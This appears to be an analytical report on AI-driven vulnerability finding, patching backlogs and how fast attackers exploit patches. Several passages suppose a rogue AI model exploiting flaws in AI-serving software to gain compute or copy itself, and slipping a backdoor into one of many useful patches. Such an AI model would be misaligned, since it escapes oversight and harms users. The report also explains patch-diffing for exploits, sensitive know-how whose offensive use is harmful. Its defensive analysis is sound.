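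How long the lead lasts depends on how quickly other developers catch up. The most important point is probably when an open-weight model reaches the same level, because anyone can download and run such a model without the developer's permission or supervision. Cloudflare's experience suggests that the lead may be shorter for finding flaws than for using them. When it put other leading models through the same pipeline, they found a fair number of the same flaws but fell short mostly when they had to combine several small flaws into one working attack. That gap may not protect defenders for long after a flaw becomes public, because OpenAI expects that within a few years even less capable models may be able to write exploits for disclosed flaws.

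A head start also depends on the attacker getting the capability later than defenders do. That is a reasonable assumption for a criminal who has to wait for a good open-weight model, but not for a rogue AI that is itself a developer's newest model, since it would have the capability from the first day. Defenders' protection would then depend on how much they had fixed using that model, or one equally good, before it went rogue.

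### Whether the stock of flaws runs out

Searching a program for flaws makes it safe in the long run only if the flaws run out. Researchers argued about whether they do long before AI could search for them, and their evidence is about searches done by people.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined public records of flaws in four operating systems. If the flaws were running out, people should have found fewer in each system as it aged, but his data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. The rate at which people reported flaws in its original code fell over seven and a half years, but slowly. Half of those flaws survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began.

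In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after their first discovery. Other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given collection within a year, so an attacker with 100 zero-days would lose only about six. This supports Rescorla's doubts about how much defensive searching achieves, at least when people do it.

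Rediscovery rates also help to estimate the total number of flaws. If two parties search the same software at random and one has found 30% of all the flaws, it will have found about 30% of those on the other's list. The overlap therefore gives a rough estimate of the share of all flaws that a party has found. If the two search in similar ways, their lists overlap more, and the estimate is too high.

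There are signs that, with AI, different researchers are finding the same flaws more often. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, have seen several cases in which AI tools identified a flaw and a different researcher later found it independently. The developers have decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. A security group also accidentally posted several unpatched Linux flaws to a public mailing list. Phoronix's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* describes six of them, and another source had reported one of the six to the kernel's developers the week before.

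By the end of OpenAI's ten days of scanning and analysis, kernel developers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws and prepared patches for 43. Another 299 were being reported and discussed in public, bringing the total to 43%. Some of that activity may have come from OpenAI's own reports, so the share that others found independently could be much lower. But even a fraction of 43% in a few months would be well above RAND's 5.7% in a year.

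When attackers and defenders find more of the same flaws, defenders mostly benefit, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts. But delay in fixing flaws also becomes more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to know about a flaw that a defender has found but not fixed.

Flaws don't yet look close to running out. OpenAI found its 948 flaws after many others had searched the same kernel with AI over the previous year. Its agents examined roughly 2.8 million lines, so they found about one exploitable flaw per 3,000 lines. That is ten times the highest density of reported flaws that Ozment and Schechter found in any batch of new OpenBSD code. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI examined a different system and chose the parts where flaws matter most. OpenBSD also had more flaws than the reports suggested. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw there, which was present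 for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

A flaw's age is a poor guide to whether anyone will find it. Qu (2026) analysed 125,183 Linux kernel bugs, many of them unrelated to security, in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*. The bugs went unnoticed for 2.1 years on average and 20.7 years at most. The true average is probably higher, because the data exclude bugs that nobody has found yet.

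Counts of fixes don't show a clear decline either. The number of CVEs fixed in each Linux release rose from roughly 500 to more than 1,500 during the year, mainly because people were searching old code with AI. Microsoft fixed 999 flaws in September and 1,413 in October, compared with 1,273 in the whole of 2025, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total*. The count fell to about 1,090 in November, but one month isn't enough to show a trend. These numbers also depend on how fast engineers can prepare fixes. A better test would be to run the same model over the same code repeatedly, fixing what it finds each time, and measure how quickly the number of new findings falls.

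Even then, the result would hold only for that model. A stronger model may notice flaws that the weaker one could never find, so each new generation can turn up more flaws in software that seemed to have none left. Defenders who scan with last year's model may be safe only from attackers who use the same model. A program has a finite number of flaws, but nobody knows how many generations of models it will take to find nearly all of them.

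Developers can also remove flaws they haven't found by deleting the code that contains them. This is one of the few defensive measures that work equally well against every future model. AI tools keep finding defects in old Linux drivers that hardly anyone uses, and maintainers have to deal with those defects anyway. In April 2026 one developer proposed removing nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for decades-old hardware, and Linux 7.3 drops other old drivers.

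### New flaws, and the few that attackers use

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* summarises data from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers for Google, on disclosed flaws and their exploitation from January 2025 to August 2026. The number of CVEs published each month doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. GTIG saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

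Although the percentage is low, the number of exploited flaws has grown. GTIG counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise from about 11 a month to 18. Zero-days contributed to this, rising from 8 a month to 11, but GTIG thinks that most of the growth comes from n-days, possibly because attackers use AI to build exploits from patches and public announcements. The count includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

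The flaws that AI finds tend to be more serious than others. Half of those that GTIG believes AI discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. GTIG rated 39% of the AI-discovered flaws low risk and 58% medium risk, compared with 69% and 28% of the rest. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium, so the most serious flaws were no more common among AI's discoveries. GTIG attributes the difference largely to people often pointing AI systems at infrastructure and sensitive boundaries. It also warns that public records undercount AI's discoveries, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud providers often fix flaws without requesting a CVE number.

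Defenders don't necessarily benefit from finding a flaw first. An AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more were doing so within a week.

AI is also adding flaws. People are writing more code with AI, and some of that code will be faulty. It is hard to tell how many flaws this adds, because a CVE entry doesn't normally record whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line. Flaws in software that runs AI systems are easier to count. GTIG recorded 2,076 of them between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. The first eight months of 2026 had at least two and a half times as many as all of 2025, but these were still only about 2.5% of all flaws disclosed in 2026.

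Half of the 2026 flaws in AI software are in frameworks that coordinate AI agents. Some of these frameworks can run code as part of their normal work, so an attacker who slips instructions into the text an agent reads may be able to run code too. Another 212 are in software that serves models to users. Nearly a quarter of those come from interfaces that don't require a login, or from servers that can be tricked into sending requests for an outsider. An attacker can use such flaws to gain access to the owner's AI chips or extract the model. Attackers are confirmed to have exploited only a handful of flaws in AI software so far. But a rogue AI system seeking computing power, or somewhere to run a copy of itself, would have more reason than most attackers to look for them.

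## Writing and checking the fix automatically

Fixing a flaw means writing a patch, checking it and releasing it. AI systems can now write many patches in under an hour. They have done less to speed up checking, which still depends on people who know the software and often have little time.

### From a flaw to a fix

An automated patching system usually works through six steps:

1. It reproduces the flaw by running a copy of the program with an input that makes it fail.
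2. It locates the mistake in the code that caused the failure.
3. It proposes a change to the code.
4. It rebuilds the program and runs the exploit again, which should now fail.
5. It runs the regression tests, which check that features that used to work still do.
6. A person reads the change and decides whether to accept it.

If the exploit still works or a test fails, the system tries another change. Each attempt gives a clear result, which suits AI agents.

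But a model can get the cause wrong. An AI system once reported a flaw in curl, an open-source program and library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the system mistook curl's correct behaviour for an error, and that its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it reported. As curl's lead developer, Stenberg could see this at once.

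Even when a flaw is real, the program may fail long after the mistake that caused it. In another curl flaw, a malicious server cancels an upload at a particular moment. The application then frees the memory that described the transfer, but curl keeps its address, called a pointer. Later, while shutting down, curl puts data from the server into that memory and uses it as if it still described the transfer. In the worst case, the server can run its own code on the victim's machine. A patch at the point of failure might stop the known exploit but leave the old pointer for other code to misuse. Stenberg says curl's developers have spent years replacing pointers like this with identifiers that curl looks up each time, which is slightly slower but tolerates more mistakes.

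A patch can also pass every test and still leave the flaw open or break normal use. Suppose a program copies a name from a file into a 32-byte space, and the file states the name's length. The exploit uses a name of 5,000 bytes, which overwrites the memory next to that space. A patch that rejects names over 4,096 bytes stops this exploit and passes the regression tests, but the attacker can switch to a name of 4,000 bytes. A patch that rejects names over 16 bytes closes the flaw, but people with longer names can no longer open their files. If no regression test uses a name of 17 to 32 bytes, this patch passes too.

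The same mistake may exist elsewhere in the program. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces fixes, many researchers immediately use AI to look for anything the fixes missed and for similar mistakes nearby. Attackers can run the same searches.

Patching systems can catch some bad patches by trying many variations of the exploit or by having a second model review the patch. CodeMender, a patching agent from Google DeepMind (2025), has a model compare the old and new code to check that the program's functions are intact, and revises the patch if the model finds a problem. The reviewing model may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the patch, though, and when CodeMender was announced in October 2025, people still reviewed every patch before submitting it. A formal proof would cover every possible input, but only for the behaviour that someone has specified.

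### Competitions with planted flaws

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two competitions for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, the systems worked on simplified programs in a controlled setting. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, they worked on real open-source software and used large language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, credits the earlier competition with pioneering automated flaw-finding and patching.

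The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in projects such as the Linux kernel and the web server nginx. *Direction for Detection* (2024) reports that they hid the flaws in each project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. A full solution had to trigger the flaw and remove it without breaking the program. The organisers also checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

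Seven teams reached the final in 2025. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, their systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. Elsewhere, DARPA gives 86% and 68%, which would match the same 54 and 43 flaws if the total were 63. Either way, the systems patched about four of every five flaws they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%.

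DARPA's widely quoted figure of $152 is the average cost of a successful task. A task could be a patch, a demonstration that a flaw exists, or an assessment of a bug report, so $152 is not the cost of a finished fix. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each flaw that at least one team patched. That is probably too high for a single system, because the teams must have duplicated much of each other's work.

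The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. They patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C ones, CyberScoop reported. Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, found and patched one of the C flaws at about the same time, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Six C flaws are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is a reason not to apply the 61% for planted flaws to real ones, particularly as much of the world's basic software is in C.

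Planted flaws are easier to work with in several ways. Experts designed them to resemble real flaws but had to choose ones that a test could confirm, which excludes mistakes where the right behaviour depends on what the owner intended. The organisers also supplied test suites and tools for triggering the flaws, which many projects lack. No maintainer had to accept the patches and live with them for years. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition by participants and organisers, found a persistent gap between what the techniques could do and how reliably whole systems worked. Models have improved a great deal since the final, so the success rates are probably out of date, but better models don't remove the other limitations.

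### Patches in real projects

DeepMind said in October 2025 that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in the six months it had been building CodeMender. Some of these projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code, according to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*. CodeMender can also rewrite code to remove a whole class of flaws. By March 2026, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, were describing a shift at Google from identifying threats to open-source software to solving them.

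OpenAI runs its programme, Patch the Planet, with Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in the AI Cyber Challenge. Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to search for vulnerabilities in projects whose maintainers have agreed to take part. The engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity rating and write a patch in the form the maintainers prefer. OpenAI says this review is essential because even its best models produce many false positives.

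Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported in June that maintainers had accepted 37 patches across the first 19 projects. By late October, Trail of Bits listed 2,036 reports in 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted 466 fixes (23%), and another 213 were waiting for a decision. Even with a firm of specialists supplying patches, the other two-thirds of the reports had no fix accepted or under review. Some of these will never need one, because the total includes reports that the engineers or maintainers closed after checking.

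### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is the largest field test so far. It gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic later extended it to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. Six outside security firms check some of the findings and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers ask for all of them.

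Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals for open-source projects on a dashboard. The table compares them with the first figures, which Help Net Security reported in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
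| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 5,087 reports in November went to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. The other 1,862 came from findings the firms had confirmed, which leaves more than 4,000 confirmed findings unreported. Some of these are duplicates or bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it has also held back many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them. Findings therefore wait first for people to check and report them, and then for maintainers to fix them.

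The number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled between May and November, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Maintainers patched about three a day. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived, although some reports won't need a patch. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. This is consistent with maintainers being overloaded, although some of the later reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without replying.

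### The dispute over the numbers

The project's best-known critic is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic had marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, and calls this a staggering failure. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to deal with first, so it benefits if people distrust long lists of findings. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells the models that produce such lists.

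Garrity's 217 comes from a ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. When Anthropic adds a finding, it first publishes only a hash, a digital fingerprint of the details, so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic did not change them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger names the project and the type of flaw only once the disclosure window closes, usually 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The dashboard's 629 also includes patches that Anthropic knows about but hasn't yet described in public.

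This delay probably explains part of the gap between 217 and 629, but it can't easily explain all of it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the two sources in early September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. The usual 45 days had passed for all 421 by 2 November, yet the ledger had grown by only 15. Anthropic may have agreed longer delays with some maintainers, or it may be slow to update the ledger, which it does only occasionally and in bulk.

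Garrity's own research suggests that 217 is too low. He has found 442 CVEs that he attributes to Anthropic, using sources that include Linux kernel changes and public advisories as well as the ledger. A CVE does not prove that a fix exists, but software makers usually publish the two together. The dashboard's 629 is therefore probably closer to the truth, although outsiders can't verify much of it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) had already called the data strange in June and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

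Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is also unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. A better measure of their performance is 629 out of 5,087. But the total of 37,966 matters more for judging the danger from an AI attacker, because an attacker with an equally good model could find many of the same flaws whether or not Anthropic has reported them.

The number of distinct, serious flaws is still well below 37,966. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if it is a real bug, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. This answers Garrity's question about how the true positive rate could rise to 94% while duplicates accumulated, but it also means the rate doesn't measure how many useful new reports maintainers receive. By Garrity's count, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 findings in its ledger as duplicates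 and withdrawn another 419. Claude also overrates severity. Of the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%.

Another of Garrity's criticisms is weaker. He argues that the flaws are not very useful to attackers because only two of the 442 CVEs, or 0.45%, are known to have been exploited. But Google's threat analysts found an even lower share, 0.23%, among all flaws disclosed in 2026. Two cases are too few to show that Anthropic's findings are more dangerous than average, but they give no reason to think the findings are less dangerous. Low exploitation could also be a sign of success, if users installed the fixes before attackers learned of the flaws.

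Garrity's concern about delay has more support. Eighteen of the flaws in the September ledger already had patches when Anthropic reported them. This is good for users, but it also shows that other people, some of whom could be attackers, were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's findings waited in the queue.

### Companies that fix their own code

Companies with paid developers have moved faster. A single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, LWN's *Firefox* reports. That was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with a previous Claude model. Anthropic said in May that customers had used Claude to patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the launch of its code-scanning product. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

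Anthropic attributes much of this difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. A company can assign more engineers and decide for itself when to release the fix. Mozilla has the same advantage even though Firefox is open source, because it has staff who know the code and it controls the release.

One quick fix can defeat several attackers. OpenAI found a Firefox flaw during safety tests of one of its models, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition. Five of the six entrants registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody broke into it at the event. Several of them had probably been relying on the patched flaw. OpenAI also reported three flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, which Google removed within days of their introduction, leaving attackers little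 time to find them.

Even companies with paid staff can fall behind on patching, as Microsoft did with its backlog of Mythos Preview findings. A large company has many products that depend on one another, and a bad patch can disrupt millions of customers.

### The people who have to check the reports

Anthropic said in May that the high-severity and critical flaws Mythos Preview found in open-source software took two weeks on average to patch. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge needed 45 minutes. The two figures cover different flaws, but they suggest faster AI patch-writing would save little of those two weeks. Most of the time probably goes on understanding the report, deciding whether the problem matters, agreeing on the right change and testing it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

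curl shows how this kind of work has changed. In April Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, predicted that the flood of reports would make maintainers' overload worse, and that attackers could use the same tools before projects had time to respond. In May Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, described the first scan of curl with Mythos Preview, which covered 178,000 lines. It produced five supposed vulnerabilities, of which curl's developers confirmed one. curl was a hard target, since few programs in C have had as much testing.

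Bad AI reports used to be the main complaint. Stenberg says invented flaws have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026, but the new problem is harder because most reports now describe something real. His team has received hundreds in a few months, all written with some help from AI. The reports usually include a working demonstration, which used to be difficult to produce, but they are far too long and often wrongly classify an ordinary bug as a vulnerability.

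Anthropic also has a backlog of findings to check. It said on 8 October that it had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and manually reviewed only about 6,000, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported. On the same day it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI-written reports straight to projects that sign up. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company's warning that nobody reviews the reports first, so some may be wrong. The service avoids the queue for Anthropic's review by leaving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic says the service is for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and the company does not set the usual 90-day deadline for unvalidated findings.

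curl signed up and received 45 reports of vulnerabilities on 5 November. Anthropic's system had rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. After several days' work, the team classified them as follows:

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Garrity had questioned Anthropic's true positive rate by citing an earlier, incomplete count, in which the team had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. In the final count, only 11% of the reports described a vulnerability, which supports Garrity's doubt, but 91% described a real problem, which is close to the 94% on Anthropic's dashboard. curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so it would probably have confirmed more earlier in the year.

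Some of the reports came with patches. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to study the report and write the fix. When Stenberg published his account, 11 of the bugs were still open. He wrote that it might be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains widely used encryption software, is more enthusiastic. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, he called Anthropic's reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately. The same article says that penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, checked 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, all rated high or critical. They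 accepted 85 and found that 11 were duplicates and one was invalid.

Stenberg and Arapov both say that the reports are usually accurate. They differ mainly on whether the findings are worth the time, and the severity of the flaws explains much of that difference. Receiving a serious flaw with a working exploit saves a maintainer a lot of work, but receiving 36 ordinary bugs labelled as vulnerabilities creates more.

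Ignoring the reports would be dangerous, because one of them may describe a serious flaw. Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find the curl flaw that could let a malicious server run code. Stenberg calls this flaw one of curl's worst in a long time. An attack would be very hard to carry out and would most likely just crash the program, but curl's developers still rated the flaw high severity and fixed it.

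curl has responded to the load by handling most vulnerabilities in public. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly, where anyone can help to assess them and suggest fixes. Only high-severity and critical flaws stay private. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws, but says that he sees no way to avoid it. The risk may be larger than the ratings suggest, because an attacker can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

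Projects could save the most time by letting AI systems accept patches without a person reading them. That may become reasonable for a company's own code if there are good tests and a quick way to undo changes. It is riskier for an open-source project that takes patches from strangers. In 2024 engineers discovered that a contributor to XZ Utils, a data-compression project, had spent years earning the maintainers' trust and had used it to plant a backdoor. A rogue AI system could send useful patches to hundreds of projects at once and hide a flaw in one of the patches. If the AI reviewers missed the flaw, the project would distribute it to users in an official update.

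## Getting patches installed before attackers turn them into exploits

Once a patch is public, system owners have to install it before attackers can study it and build an exploit. AI has made studying patches much faster, but installing them still depends on testing, maintenance schedules and staff time.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

A correct patch for the earlier program, which copies a name from a file into a 32-byte space, might add a single line that rejects names longer than 32 bytes. An attacker who compares the old and new versions will see that line and can guess that the old version mishandles long names. The attacker then only has to build a file with a long name that makes the old version do something useful to them, such as run their code. This also works for closed-source software because tools can compare the finished programs, although the differences are harder to read.

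David Brumley and three colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008) that much of the work of turning a patch into an exploit could be automated. Their system compared a program with its patched version, looked for checks the patch had added, and worked out an input that would fail one of them. Such an input is a good candidate for an exploit of the old version. The method produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches released through Windows Update, though Brumley and colleagues accepted that it would not always work.

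Large language models can handle a wider range of patches, read the maker's announcement, follow a change through several files and correct an exploit that fails. Google's analysts think this is why attackers find AI more useful for n-days than for zero-days, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. An AI system looking for a zero-day has to search a whole program, while one working on an n-day mainly reads two versions of the code and the notes on what changed.

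Some attackers exploit flaws that a patch has missed. On 31 July 2026, N-able discovered that an attacker had found a way round an earlier patch for N-central, its program that IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. N-able released a new fix in early August and then a second, which customers had to install even if they already had the first, according to Help Net Security's *N-able ships second N-central hotfix as attackers keep exploiting CVE-2026-18577* (2026).

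### Attacks that begin with a patch

In November 2026 Google reported that an attacker had automated the whole process of turning security patches into exploits. Google's analysts found the system, called exploit_agent, on a server that was open to the internet (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). It used several large language models, some of which ran on the operator's own machines, where no AI company could cut off access.

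exploit_agent ran continuously. It compared popular web applications before and after each patch, identified the likely flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it, and no person had to approve the attack. The server also held stolen data and scripts for later steps of an intrusion, including one that removed web shells left by rival attackers. Two months earlier, Google had said that it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system like this against real targets.

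It is less clear how well exploit_agent worked. Google has not said how many organisations the system attacked, and NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google has not explicitly tied the stolen data to any exploit the system wrote. But Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the attacker used AI to automate every step up to gaining unauthorised access to organisations. This suggests at least some of the attacks succeeded.

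The attack on the print-management software PaperCut, in which one actor compromised at least 440 installations, better shows how fast attackers can move. PaperCut warned customers on 27 August 2026 that someone was exploiting its software, and released patches the next day. Those first attacks used zero-days. A different campaign began on 31 August, when the flaws were already n-days. GreyNoise, which studies attackers through a network of sensors, reconstructed that campaign's timeline.

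| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | Downloaded PaperCut's warning and the software from before and after the patch |
| 15:54 | Compared the two versions and developed exploits |
| 16:35 | Built a practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
| 18:39 | Ran code on the first real victim's server, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Confirmed administrator rights over that victim's whole network |
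| 1 September, 08:30 | Launched the full campaign, entering 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in an hour |

The attacker went from an empty workspace to a real break-in in just under four hours. A person was still involved, since the system asked for permission to continue at 16:04. The attacker also searched for exploits that other people had published, so the attack may not have come entirely from comparing versions. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which covers a campaign that used the same flaws, concludes that AI mattered most because it saved human effort, and that it did not contribute a new kind of exploit. The tools in that campaign could attack 200 systems at once and retry failures up to 100 times.

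Owners had about three days to install the patches before the attacker described by GreyNoise reached the first victim. Many could not have done so without upgrading to a newer version of PaperCut. The security firm Huntress found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 installations it tracks were too old for any of the patches then available, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026).

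For BeyondTrust's remote-access software, the first known attacks came at most four days after the flaw was published. Administrators of WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, had far less time after fixes for a serious pair of flaws came out on 17 July 2026. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records the first suspicious probes at 23:29 UTC that evening, and UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* puts the gap at an hour and a half. Probes are not break-ins, but working exploits soon followed. Securonix says that people used AI to compare the patched and unpatched versions and published exploits before most administrators had patched.

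### When the fix leaks early

The comparison became possible before the official release of the patch for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language is known. In October 2026, PHP's developers were preparing fixes for two flaws that let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. They planned to publish the flaws and fixes together on 21 October.

On 20 October someone posted the PHP flaws' CVE numbers on a public forum, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports. Within hours a researcher had published what seemed to be the full details and two exploits, though iTnews could not confirm that the exploits worked (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026). An early copy of the fixed code and a video of an attack also appeared before the official release.

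At least one attacker may have known about the flaws even earlier. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* lists an attempt to exploit them that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, saw on decoy servers on 17 October. The developers released the fixes on 21 October, and AWS reported broad exploitation the same day. Security teams then had to test hundreds of published exploits that did not work, most of them probably written with AI, while watching for real attacks.

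PHP's developers had given the fixes to Linux distributions in advance so that users could get updated packages quickly. This shortens the time to install a patch, but every additional person who receives a secret fix could leak it. Sharing the fix with fewer people reduces that risk, but more users then have to wait for an update after the flaw becomes public.

### What the averages measure

These cases attracted attention partly because they were fast, so they may not be typical. For a broader figure, Czarniak cites the mean time to exploit in *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. It was −7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average seven days before the patch was released.

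The mean can be negative only because it includes zero-days. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and one flaw 115 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though owners had five days to patch nine of the ten. Google's counts, as Help Net Security reports them, imply that about five in eight of the flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026 were zero-days when attackers first used them. Installing patches faster could not have stopped the earliest attacks on those flaws, but it could have stopped later ones, as with PaperCut.

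For defenders, the best figures come from the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Exploited flaws accounted for 31% of the incidents it analysed, compared with 13% for stolen or misused passwords, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). To measure patching, Verizon looked at the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the results for about 13,000 organisations:

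- They had fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier.
- The median time to fix one fully was 43 days, up from 32.

The 43 days probably covers only the quarter of flaws that organisations fully fixed, since the rest have no completion date. The true delay would therefore be longer. However, many of the unfinished flaws were fixed on some machines. Verizon found that 58% of flaws were partly fixed and 16% were not fixed at all (Blizine, 2026).

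Much of the data comes from Qualys, a security company. Abbasi (2026) says in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymised repair records over four years of reports. Organisations that keep such records probably patch better than others.

Defenders seem to have done at least as much work despite the decline. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the median organisation had 50% more of these known-exploited flaws to patch than a year earlier. An organisation that fully fixed 38% of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed 38 and then 39. Security Point Break (2026) gives Verizon's figures for a wider set of repairs, which show the same problem. Organisations fixed about 30% more individual cases in 2025, but the total number of cases grew by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million.

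These figures predate the 2026 surge in AI flaw-finding. The number of published flaws has since doubled again, so unless organisations have become much faster at patching, the next report will probably show a larger backlog.

### The arithmetic of slow patching

A simple way to describe patching speed is the half-life, h, which is the number of days in which owners patch half of the machines that are still open. If that rate stays constant, then:

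- share of machines still open after t days = 2^(−t/h)

| Time since the patch | h = 30 days | h = 7 days | h = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96% |
| 1 day | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| 4 days | 91% | 67% | 6% |
| 30 days | 50% | 5% | almost none |

Faster attacks would matter most to owners who patch quickly. If AI cut the time to build an exploit from four days to 90 minutes, an attacker who struck as soon as it was ready would find more machines still unpatched. The share would rise from 6% to 96% where the half-life of unpatched machines is one day, but only from 91% to 99.9% where it is 30 days.

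For slow patchers, the greater danger is that attackers will exploit more flaws. When building an exploit took an expert days of work, attackers ignored most published flaws, so a machine left unpatched for a month often came to no harm. A system like exploit_agent can try to build an exploit from every patch for a popular program. Attackers still use only a tiny share of published flaws, so they have plenty of others to try, although many would be of little use to them.

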